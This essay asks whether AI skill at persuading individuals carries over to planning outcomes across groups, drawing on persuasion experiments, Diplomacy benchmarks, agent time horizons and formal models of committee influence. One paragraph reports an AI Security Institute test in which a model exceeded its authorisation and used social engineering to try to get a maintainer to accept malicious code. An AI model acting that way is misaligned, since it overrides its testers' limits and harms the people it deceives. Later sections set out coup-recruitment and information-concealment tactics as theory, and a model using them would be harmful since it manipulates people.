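# Does Skill at Persuading One Person Carry Over to Planning Social Outcomes Across Many People?

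## What one-shot persuasion and strategic social planning are

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change people's minds in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that they now do so better than champion debaters and professional canvassers. But changing one person's mind rarely brings about a strike, a merger or a new rule, because each needs several people to act, often in the right order and over weeks. Whether an AI system that is good at persuading one person is therefore good at getting a group to act is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on how one defines the two abilities.

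One-shot persuasion means changing one person's belief or choice in a single message or conversation. Strategic social planning means choosing and adapting a series of steps to influence several people so that their combined actions produce an intended outcome.

Suppose a housing co-operative forbids dogs, and a resident wants a bylaw that allows them. The resident has ten minutes to persuade a neighbour who opposes it, and might point to similar buildings that allow dogs where nobody complains, or offer a rule about leashes. The persuasion has worked if the neighbour leaves in favour of the bylaw.

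Getting the bylaw adopted is a different task from persuading one person. A nine-member committee votes in a month, and the bylaw needs five votes. The resident has to find out who sets the agenda and which members follow the treasurer's lead, and decide whether to see the chair before or after writing a draft. Dropping the clause on large dogs wins one member but may lose another. In the third week, the resident learns that a supporter will miss the vote. The resident could persuade everyone they talk to and still fail because the item never reached the agenda. The bylaw could also pass without changing anyone's opinion of dogs, if a member who dislikes them supports it in exchange for votes for a bicycle shed. Persuasion is useful throughout, but it is only one of the skills the task requires.

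Writers on AI often use "persuasion" to cover more than a ten-minute conversation. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) uses it for a "loose family of abilities" that includes deception, relationship-building and changing what a whole group takes for granted. Linch guesses that current AI falls somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in this broad sense, while accepting that AI beats experts in single conversations. These two judgments are compatible because they concern different abilities.

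Both abilities seem to call on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. In the classic test, a child hears that Sally puts a marble in a basket and that someone moves it to a box while she is not looking. The child is then asked where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the basket" appears to be keeping track of what Sally believes rather than where the marble is. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, point out that a child could also answer correctly by following the simple rule that people look for things where they last saw them. They are more interested in what they call planning theory of mind, which means choosing actions that change what someone believes or does, based on a model of what that person knows and wants. The resident who learns that a neighbour is afraid of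 barking, and therefore brings round a quiet old dog, is using planning theory of mind.

Forecasters care about the difference because AI might become good at persuasion before it becomes good at planning. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" well before its general intelligence passed the human level. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reproduces his post, which does not say when AI would become good at planning. If planning develops alongside persuasion, AI will be able to organise people behind a goal early, while it is still weak at much else. If planning has to wait for general intelligence, there will be a period when AI can win arguments but cannot run a campaign. Altman's worry may be closer to the second case, because in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the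 Future of Intelligence* (2025) he ranked accidental persuasion by AI above intentional takeover, and accidental persuasion needs no plan. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists "strategizing" and "social manipulation" separately among six "superpowers", according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter.

### How researchers score each ability

Persuasion is easier to measure than planning. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political attitudes, each persuadee (the person whose mind is to be changed) first rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or a chatbot that discussed a neutral, non-political subject. Afterwards, they rated the policy again. The persuasive effect is the average difference in final agreement, in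 percentage points, between people who talked with a persuader and people who had the neutral chat, adjusted for their initial ratings.

The neutral chat is used to measure how much opinions change without persuasion. Suppose residents start at an average of 40 on the dog bylaw. Those who discuss it end at 52, and those who chat about gardening end at 42. The persuasive effect is 10 points, not 12, because two points of the change happened without persuasion, perhaps just from answering the same question twice.

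Researchers can also measure persuasion by a choice instead of a rating. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people a £1 bonus and recorded how much of it they donated to a charity after the conversation. Moore and colleagues recorded whether the target chose the persuader's preferred proposal out of three.

The natural way to score planning is by whether the intended outcome happened, such as whether the committee adopted the bylaw. This is what we want to know, but a month of work yields only a single yes or no, which depends heavily on luck. Hackenburg and colleagues could average over 18,978 conversations, but observing that many committees would be impractical.

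Researchers therefore turn to games, which are quick to repeat and have rules that settle who won. The best known for this purpose is Diplomacy, a board game from 1959. Seven players each command a European power in the years before the First World War. The board has 34 supply centres, each of which supports one army or fleet for the player who holds it. A player who holds 18 centres at the end of a game year wins. Each season, the players talk, privately or openly, but no promise is binding. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. There are no dice and all units are equally strong, so an attack succeeds only if more units back it than back the defender, and the extra backing often has to come from another player. Full-press Diplomacy lets players send each other messages, while in no-press Diplomacy they can signal only through their moves.

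Outright wins are too rare and too crude a measure to be the only score, so researchers also award points for lesser results. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had language models play the full-press game and gave each player one point for every year it survived and one for every supply centre it held at the end. A winner also gets a point for each year remaining before the time limit. In a game that stops in 1925, a player who survives with three centres therefore finishes 13 points ahead of one who was eliminated in 1915. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) used the no-press game and a sum-of-squares score, which divides the square of each player's number of centres by the total of all players' squares. If three players are left with 17, 10 and 7 centres, the leader holds half the board and gets about 66% of the points. The choice of formula matters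 because the first rewards staying alive and the second rewards being ahead.

Neither formula accounts for how a player reached the result, so a player can earn the same points by talking well, using good tactics or benefiting from a neighbour's mistake. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) addresses the same problem in games where some players hide which side they are on. Besides wins, it tracks "social reading" and "social influence" (roughly, understanding the other players and swaying them) to distinguish good social reasoning from wins due to favourable circumstances. Without some check of this kind, a planning score is weaker evidence about planning than it looks.

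### Turns, people and time

Researchers often describe persuasion experiments as "multi-turn", where a turn is one message and its reply. Having several turns is only a small step towards planning. The conversations in the attitude experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues had a median of six turns and lasted a median of 14 minutes, and each persuader talked to one person throughout. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) uses what its subtitle calls "a Multi-Step Persuasion Task". The task does involve several steps, since the persuader may have to ask what the target values before deciding which facts to disclose, but there is only one target and one dialogue.

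The number of turns, the number of people and the elapsed time can each vary while the other two stay put.

| Task | Turns | People to move | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaflet under the door | One message | One reader | A minute |
| Attitude experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues | Median of six | One | Median of 14 minutes |
| Persuasion game of Moore and colleagues | Several | One | One conversation |
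| Full-press Diplomacy as Duffy and colleagues ran it | Up to three rounds of messages before each set of orders | Six rivals | Up to 25 game years |
| The dog bylaw | As many as it takes | Nine committee members | A month |

Persuasion becomes planning when what the persuader does with one person depends on what happened with another, not simply when more people are involved. The resident is planning when the treasurer's answer on Monday changes what the resident offers the chair on Tuesday. A campaign that texts with ten thousand voters is carrying out one-shot persuasion ten thousand times, as long as nothing it does in one conversation depends on what happened in another.

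The time spans in this research are also easy to misread. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about their attitudes again five to ten months later, which shows how long the effect of a conversation lasts. They did not test what a persuader could do with ten months, and they leave the effect of repeated conversations to future work. In Diplomacy, by contrast, decades pass on the board, but players don't change jobs or forget promises over a summer, as committee members do.

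### Three senses of transfer

Transfer means that skill at one task carries over to another. People who ask whether persuasion transfers to planning may mean any of three claims, and each needs its own test.

- **Ranking.** The models that are best at persuasion are also best at planning. To test this, give a set of models both tasks and compare the two orders.
- **Training.** Making a model better at persuasion makes it better at planning. To test this, train it on the one task and measure the other before and after.
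- **Prediction.** Knowing a model's persuasion score makes a forecast of its planning score more accurate. To test this, make the forecast with and without the persuasion score, for models that played no part in building the forecast.

Two skills can go together in the same people even when training one does little to improve the other, and chess is an example. Chess players do better than other people on tests of planning, numerical ability and reasoning, by about half a standard deviation according to a meta-analysis cited in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled the studies of chess lessons for children and found small to moderate benefits, which shrank as the quality of the experiments rose. They concluded that skills rarely carry over between distant subjects. A likely explanation for the chess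 players' higher scores is that people who already reason well take up chess and stay with it.

The same example illustrates the prediction test. A child's chess rating would help a stranger guess the child's mark in mathematics, but a teacher who has seen the child's other marks might learn nothing from it. For language models, the equivalent of those other marks is general capability, meaning what a model's scores on unrelated tests have in common. Larger and better-trained models tend to do better at most things, so persuasion and planning scores could rise together across models without any specific link between the two skills. A persuasion score is useful to a forecaster if it improves a prediction of planning skill already based on general capability.

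Training can also improve a model on games it wasn't trained on without preserving its rank against other models. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained small models on three games in which a hidden minority tries to escape detection by the rest. The models first imitated the moves of winning players, then learned by playing on their own, where the only feedback was whether they won or lost and a penalty for unreadable moves. The researchers then tested them on those games and three others of the same family. Against the larger model that had been its opponent in training, the smallest model's win rate rose from 29% to 81% on the trained games and from 20% to 37% on the untrained ones. Some skill carried over, though part of the gain may come only from learning to submit moves in the right format.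 OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no such training, won 58% of both sets, so the small model ranked far above it on the trained games but far below it on the untrained ones.

Persuasion scores can help predict planning performance even if the two skills don't rank the models of interest in the same order. A very low persuasion score is a good reason to expect failure at planning, because a model too weak to hold a coherent conversation will not steer a committee. Among models that all converse fluently, however, the ranking on persuasion might be unrelated to the ranking on planning.

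How far training carries over seems to depend on how alike the tasks are. He and colleagues raised a mid-sized model from 39% to 54% on the untrained games, but its results did not change significantly in other kinds of game, such as those built on bluffing. The gain was also fragile. A second run of the same training reached 51%, then fell with more practice to 38%, about where the model had started. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a separate copy of one small model in each of six settings, including haggling over a price and scheduling a meeting, and tested every copy in all six. Training carried over between settings with a similar structure. Training on one broad negotiation over several issues helped in nearly every setting, while training in structurally isolated settings didn't help in any other. Transfer was also strongly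 directional, so practice in one setting could help more in a second than the reverse. If this holds more widely, persuasion practice could improve planning even if planning practice does not improve persuasion, or the other way round. Neither team trained a model to change one person's mind and then tested it on moving a group.

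## Four answers to the question and what each predicts

Until somebody runs that experiment, forecasts have to rely on related evidence, which supports four different answers. First, persuasion and planning may both come from general capability, so that a good persuader will soon be a good planner. Second, they may be separate abilities. Third, planning across people may just be persuasion combined with the planning that AI systems already do in other work. Fourth, ability may matter less than whether people pay attention to an AI and trust it. Most of this evidence comes from research on other questions, so its relevance to social planning usually has to be inferred.

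### One ability

The case for a single ability starts with the finding that AI models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the rankings of models on more than a dozen benchmarks, using the models each pair of benchmarks had in common. The median correlation across pairs was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for those in different categories.

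When test scores correlate this strongly, one number per model can summarise most of the results. Principal component analysis finds that number by adding up each model's scores, with each test weighted so that the totals capture as much of the variation between models as possible. With ten uncorrelated tests, the best total would capture about a tenth of the variation. If every pair of tests correlated at 0.73, it would capture (1 + 9 × 0.73) ÷ 10, or about 76%.

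In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the weighted total that best summarizes a large collection of benchmark scores captures about half of their variation. All the weights are positive and most are similar, so doing better at science questions, coding or computer games raises a model's total. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

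None of the benchmarks Epoch AI lists tests persuasion. But if general capability has raised scores in such different subjects, it has probably improved persuasion and planning too, since both depend on understanding language and reasoning about consequences. Persuasion scores would then be an early sign of planning ability, and a convenient one, because persuasion is much quicker to measure.

Benchmarks agree less about models of similar ability. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, will lose to Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, on almost any test, and Epoch AI warns that including models from a wide range of release dates raises the correlations between benchmarks. Forecasters usually care about the leading models of the day, whose ranking can depend on the subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's overall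 index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

Even with a correlation of 0.73, a model's rank on one test accounts for only about half the variation in its rank on another (0.73² ≈ 0.53). Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation in a group of five tests, but also that a coding test and a knowledge test barely correlated (0.04). Persuasion and planning could also be weakly correlated.

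The reason a common factor exists also matters, and Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and their scores rise together because developers work on all of them to meet customer demand. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker pattern, where models that are good at operating computers and doing office tasks tend to be worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fit this pattern best were all Claude models, and Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents.

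If the link between the two skills is contingent, persuasion scores would predict planning only while developers put similar effort into both. A company that trained its model to sell subscriptions might raise the model's persuasion score without improving its planning. Persuasion experiments suggest that this could happen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes a study of 19 models and more than 42,000 people in Britain, in which larger models were more persuasive, but further training aimed at persuasion made more difference than size. A high persuasion score may therefore reflect that training rather than the model's general capability.

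Altman's prediction that AI would become superhuman at persuasion early is consistent with the one-ability answer. A common factor concerns how models compare with each other, not when they overtake people. Because people are better at some tasks than others, models may overtake them early on one task and late on another, even if both tasks draw on the same ability.

### Two abilities

A persuader can do well while knowing very little about the other person. In the British study that Simon describes, models were more persuasive when they included more facts in their answers, but tailoring the answers to people's attitudes and demographics made little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise attributed AI's advantage over expert humans to the amount of information it supplied. A persuader who relies on facts can use largely the same facts with everyone.

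That would not get the dog bylaw through the committee. The resident needs to know that the treasurer worries about cleaning costs, that two other members vote with the treasurer, and that the chair hates being the last to hear about anything, which facts about dogs won't reveal. On the two-ability view, planning across people requires a working model of each person and of the relations between them, and a persuasion score is poor evidence that an AI has such a model.

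Relations matter most when people act on what they think others will do. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, gives the example of making people believe that all the other generals support a coup, a belief that can be self-fulfilling. If a general already despises the government and stays loyal only for fear of acting alone, a better argument against the government achieves nothing. The plotter has to work out what each general expects of the others and whose word each would accept, and finish before they compare what they've been told.

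Moore and colleagues come close to this answer, because they found that language models can persuade people without planning theory of mind. But they studied persuasion of one person at a time, so their result doesn't show that influencing a group takes more of this ability.

An AI that persuades without modelling people may still be able to model them. If facts are enough to persuade someone about policy, an AI that can model people has little need to do so. Evidence for two separate abilities would have to come from tasks where modelling people helps and where AIs with high persuasion scores still fail.

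Researchers could also look for a separate ability statistically, as *AGC-Bench* (2026) did for creativity. It tested 83 models in six creative domains and found that one factor captured 81.5% of the variation. To check whether that factor might just be general capability, the researchers removed the part of the scores that fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) could account for, and the creativity factor remained. Fluid reasoning is only one part of general capability, so a check for social planning should remove more than that. If social planning is a separate ability, scores on coalition games, negotiations and simulated committees should still correlate with each other after the correction, but not with persuasion scores.

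### Persuasion plus general planning

An agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, may not need a separate social skill to plan outcomes that involve many people. If it can persuade individuals and carry out long tasks, it could treat winning a committee's support as a long task in which some of the steps are conversations. It could do research to find out who sets the agenda, and keep notes to remember what the treasurer said on Monday. On this view, agents will combine the two skills as soon as a goal requires both.

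Something like this has already happened, though with only one person to persuade, which is a long way from a committee. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing a model on a cybersecurity challenge when the model went beyond what the testers had authorised. Among other things, it used social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, to try to make the maintainer of an open-source project accept malicious code. This persuasion was one step in a longer plan. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions the incident only briefly.

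Other work makes it easier to judge how far agents can plan. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times people on a large set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. As Fithian (2026) explains in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of solving. At the start of 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours. However, Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were very long.

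*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a month of full-time work after two more doublings, or about seven months. But the same proportional increase in task length can be harder to achieve for longer tasks. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found it much easier for models to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

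A time horizon measures hours of work, excluding waiting. The dog bylaw takes a month, but the resident may spend only ten hours on it. If length were the only obstacle, agents could already do the task.

The more serious doubt is that the two kinds of work differ. A software agent can run its code to see whether it works, but a resident who has talked to the treasurer can't check the effect that way and sees only one vote, at the end. Agents do noticeably worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents' performance "drops substantially"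 when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

Results from office work support the same conclusion. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest general capability scores.

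Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based forecasts of task length with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the forecasts were 33 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times Google's. These ratios depend on how one converts benchmark scores into hours and which real tasks the companies count, so they deserve less weight than the finding that the forecasts were higher than the real-work figures.

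ORGWorld is the closest of these tests to social planning. Agents work through simulated nine-hour days in which their duties change and they have to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Following those rules is still a good deal easier than getting the organisation to change them. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays*.

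People who think persuasion plus planning is enough can accept all of this and reply that agents are not yet good at open-ended planning of any kind, so we should expect them to struggle with committees too. That is fair, but it makes their view hard to refute for now. A proper test would compare social tasks with other tasks that are as long and as hard to check. If an agent could plan a research project as well as an employee can but still couldn't get a proposal approved at the weekly meeting, it would be missing some ability other than persuasion and planning.

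### Attention, trust and standing

The remaining answer has the clearest advocates. Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants have volunteered to read long messages full of information, they trust the AI by default, and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. A political canvasser, by contrast, first has to get people to listen. Simon similarly calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, arguing that it is difficult to get someone's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold.

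Campaign costs show how much the first of these matters. A chatbot can hold a conversation for almost nothing, but the campaign still has to pay to reach voters. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes this expense and puts AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That is a useful saving of between a quarter and about a half.

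Standing may matter more in a group than in a conversation. Only a member can put the dog bylaw on the agenda, and only someone with a vote can trade that vote for support on the bicycle shed. An AI can do neither unless a member acts for it, however well it argues.

Conditions can also favour AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, but a language model instructed to argue against the participant's position wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had said that an AI can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed, which makes arguing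 with it seem pointless.

These studies support the view that influence depends on more than the persuader's skill, since the skill was the same in both groups. They give less support to the view that people's attitudes towards AI will limit its influence. The advantage may not extend to coalitions, because somebody who thinks an AI's position can't change has little reason to offer it a compromise.

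Attention and trust also depend more on ability than this answer suggests. If the chair ignores the resident, the resident can ask the treasurer to raise the matter, and choosing the right messenger is part of social planning. A good enough planner could therefore get around some of the barriers that stop a good persuader. Tadepalli partly allows for this by treating real-world persuasion as a "fuzzy" task, whose results are hard to evaluate, and asking whether AI's progress on checkable tasks will extend to it. On that view, getting heard is partly a skill that AI might learn.

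The weak effects of AI in recent campaigns fit more than one answer. People may be refusing to listen, or the AI systems may be poor at working out whom to approach and through whom. Linch rates AI lower outside the laboratory than inside it, partly because persuasion-heavy industries have adopted AI no faster than other office work, whereas software engineers have adopted it very quickly. Slow adoption could reflect missing skill or customers who don't want to hear from a machine, so Linch's two ratings don't show what causes the gap.

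### Where the answers part

Suppose researchers compare models of equal general capability and ask whether the better persuaders are also the better planners. If planning across people is persuasion plus general planning, they should be, since persuasion is one of the two ingredients. The one-ability and two-ability answers both predict that they are not, the first because general capability accounts for the whole link between the skills, and the second because there was little link to begin with. To distinguish these two answers, researchers have to look at the scores before adjusting for general capability, especially among the leading models.

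Games have a different limitation, because they can give an AI an audience and bargaining power that it may lack elsewhere. In full-press Diplomacy, for example, every player can write to every other and has a country's armies to bargain with. A win is evidence of the AI's ability, but we can't infer much from it about whether people outside the game would listen.

| Point of difference | One ability | Two abilities | Persuasion plus general planning | Attention, trust and standing |
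|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of conversational success | General capability, so stronger models persuade better | Facts and fluency, with little need to model the persuadee | A persuasion skill that an agent can also use within a longer task | Willing and attentive persuadees, as well as skill |
| What groups add | More of the same difficulty | The need to model each member and the relations between them | More steps to plan and more to remember | More people who may ignore or distrust the AI, and rules about who can act |
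| What wins strategy games | The highest general capability | Modelling the other players; persuasive talk alone adds little | Strong planning and strong persuasion in the same agent | Ability, because the game supplies an audience and standing |
| Whether scores move together once general capability is removed | No, although they move together strongly before | No, and only weakly before among leading models | Yes, where the game depends on talk | No firm prediction for games; neither score says much about influence outside |
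| Whether laboratory effects appear outside | Yes, and more so with each stronger model | In single conversations, but not in efforts that need coordination | Yes, once agents handle long, open-ended tasks reliably | Rarely, unless the AI already has people's attention and trust |

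## What planning across a group adds to persuading its members

Planning across a group involves more than repeated persuasion. Being more persuasive doesn't always improve the chance of winning a vote, and a vote can be won without changing anyone's mind. Political scientists, economists and computer scientists have worked out examples of both. None of them had AI in mind, and most of their examples are simple enough to check by hand.

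### Whom to talk to

Suppose a seven-member school board will vote on starting lessons an hour later, and the motion needs four votes. Two members are firm supporters, each 95% likely to vote yes, and two are firm opponents, each 5% likely. The other three are undecided, each 40% likely. Each member's vote is independent of the others'. The organiser has time for three talks before the meeting. A talk adds 10 percentage points to an undecided member's chance of voting yes, and nothing to a firm member's.

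The four firm members will most likely cast two yes votes between them. The probability that both supporters vote yes and both opponents vote no is 0.95⁴, or about 0.815. Two yes votes also result if one supporter and one opponent switch sides, which has a probability of 0.095 × 0.095, or about 0.009, so the total is about 0.824. The motion then needs at least two of the three undecided members. With no talks, the probability of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

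The table covers the other cases. The last three columns give the chance that the undecided members supply the missing votes, and the bottom row gives the sum of these chances, each weighted by its value in the second column.

| Yes votes from firm members | Chance | Votes still needed | No talks | Three talks with undecided members | One talk with an undecided member, two with firm ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
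| 4 | 0.002 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.086 | 1 | 0.784 | 0.875 | 0.820 |
| 2 | 0.824 | 2 | 0.352 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.086 | 3 | 0.064 | 0.125 | 0.080 |
| 0 | 0.002 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Motion passes** | | | **0.37** | **0.50** | **0.41** |

The organiser is equally persuasive in the last two columns. After wasting two talks, the organiser would have to add about 31 points to the one undecided member, instead of 10, to reach 0.50, so in this example choosing the right people helps as much as being about three times as persuasive.

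Still, this is barely planning, because the organiser could decide on all three talks before seeing how any of them went. That changes if the members influence each other. Suppose two of the undecided members always vote the way the third, their leader, does. The motion then passes with probability 0.40 if the organiser talks to nobody. Talking to a follower doesn't change this, even if the talk goes well, but one talk with the leader raises it to 0.50, as much as three talks achieved before.

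Working out whom to approach in a large group is hard, even with a full map of who influences whom. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, asked which few people to win over first so that as many others as possible eventually follow. In one of their models, each person gives some weight to each acquaintance and joins once the acquaintances who have joined carry enough combined weight. Outsiders can't see how much weight a given person needs, so the model sets that amount at random. In another model, everyone who joins gets one chance to bring in each acquaintance. Finding the best set of people is NP-hard in both models, so no known method is fast on every large network.

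A simple method does fairly well anyway. The organiser picks the person who would bring in the most others, then the person who would add the most beyond those, and so on. Kempe and colleagues proved that this greedy method achieves at least about 63% of the best possible result. They also tried it on a network of 10,748 physicists, treating joint papers as ties. In the model with random thresholds, it reached about 18% more people than picking the physicists with the most ties, and over 40% more than picking those closest on average to everyone else. Well-connected people are often connected to each other, so picking a second one may add few new followers. In a version where each tie had a 10% chance of passing the idea on, even picking at random beat picking by number of ties or by closeness once the organiser picked more than 12 people.

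These models assume that the organiser persuades everyone they approach first, so the differences between methods come entirely from the choice of people.

The guarantee also depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a new recruit never adds more to a large group than to a smaller one within it. Coups don't meet this condition. In Linch's example of the generals, suppose that each will join only after two others have. Winning over one general then brings in nobody else, so the greedy method has no basis for choosing whom to recruit first. Kempe and colleagues showed that when people have fixed thresholds like these, no fast method can guarantee even a modest fraction of the best result, assuming that P is not equal to NP, as is widely believed.

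### Whom to approach first, and what the others should know

The order in which a planner approaches members starts to matter when they learn from each other's decisions. In *Consensus Building*, Caillaud and Tirole (2007) study a sponsor who wants a committee to approve a project. Members don't know at first whether the project would benefit or harm them. They could find out by reading a report from the sponsor, but that takes effort.

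Suppose a member gains 10 if the project turns out well for them, loses 10 if it turns out badly, and loses 2 by reading the report. Let *p* be the member's initial estimate of the chance of a gain. Approving without reading is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 0.5. Reading is worth 10*p* − 2, because a reader approves only after finding a gain. Reading is therefore better than rejecting the project outright when *p* is above 0.2, and better than approving it unread when *p* is below 0.8. A member won't read the report if *p* is below 0.2 (a "hard-core opponent") or above 0.8 (a "champion").

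Now suppose that a head teacher and a bursar must both approve a project. The head's estimate is 0.6 and the bursar's is 0.4, and anything that benefits the bursar also benefits the head. If the sponsor gives the report to the bursar, the project passes with probability 0.4. If the sponsor gives it to the head instead, and the head approves, the bursar learns that the project benefits the head, which it must do to benefit the bursar. The bursar's estimate rises to 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67, which is high enough for the bursar to approve without reading the report. The project therefore passes with probability 0.6. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade.

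Making the head even keener doesn't help. At 0.9, the head is a champion and approves without reading the report, so the bursar learns nothing from the approval. The bursar has to read the report after all, and the chance of passing falls back to 0.4. As Caillaud and Tirole put it, "too strong a support is no useful support". In an experiment that measured only the change in the head's opinion, this would count as a success for the persuader.

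Adding someone with a veto can make approval more likely, which could not happen if persuading a group only meant persuading each member separately. Suppose that half of all potential members are willing to read a report on the project and have a 0.4 chance of liking the project once they do, while the other half are hard-core opponents who won't read it. One member chosen at random approves with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If two randomly chosen members must agree, there is a 75% chance that at least one is willing to read the report. If the other will follow a member who likes the project, it passes with probability 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3.

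All of this depends on the members having related interests. If the benefits to each are independent, Caillaud and Tirole find that the sponsor has no group strategy and must deal with each member as if that person decided alone. The school board with independent votes is close to this case, so the organiser only had to choose the right three people. If what is good for one member tends to be bad for another, approval by the first makes the second harder to win over.

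In larger committees, the best person to approach may be someone who already leans towards yes. Suppose seven members have initial estimates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, and four votes are enough for approval. Suppose also that a project good for one member is good for everyone who started out more favourable. The fourth member is the swing voter. Giving that member the report leads to approval with probability 0.4. Giving it to the second member instead works with probability 0.7, because the second member's approval raises the fourth's estimate to 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57. Giving it to the first member, a champion, would be no use. This assumes that members can see who has read the report and can discuss it before they vote. Caillaud and Tirole call the second member the "informational pivot", meaning the most favourable member whose approval after reading the report would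 convince the swing voter.

A sponsor can also gain by keeping members unsure of what the others know. Suppose two members each start with a 0.4 belief that the project is good, and it is either good for both or bad for both. If the sponsor openly gives one of them the report, the project passes with probability 0.4. The sponsor could instead secretly give the report to the first member a quarter of the time, to the second a quarter of the time, and to nobody half the time. A member who gets no report then thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other has it. Approving without the report is worth 4 on average if the other member has it, because the other will block a bad project, and −2 if nobody has it. The average payoff is one third of 4 minus two thirds of 2, which is zero, so the member is just willing to approve. The project therefore passes whenever nobody gets the report and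 40% of the time otherwise, for a total probability of 0.7.

The scheme fails if the two members talk before the vote and discover that neither has read anything. It also requires them to know the odds and to trust the sponsor to stick to them, which are demanding conditions for a school board. Caillaud and Tirole compare a related scheme to a familiar trick of conference organisers, who interest two well-known speakers by telling each that the other will probably come. Their calculations put an upper limit on what a sponsor could achieve with fully rational members, but don't show how often real committees behave this way.

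### Which options come to a vote

An organiser can also win without changing what anyone believes or wants. Suppose three blocs of equal size must choose between options A, B and C. The first bloc ranks them A, B, C; the second ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two blocs prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever option the group chooses, a majority would prefer another.

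A chair who wants A to win can hold the first vote between B and C, then put the winner against A. If everyone votes for whichever of the two options they prefer, B beats C with the votes of the first two blocs, and A then beats B with the votes of the first and third. The chair could also have made B or C win by keeping that option out of the first vote.

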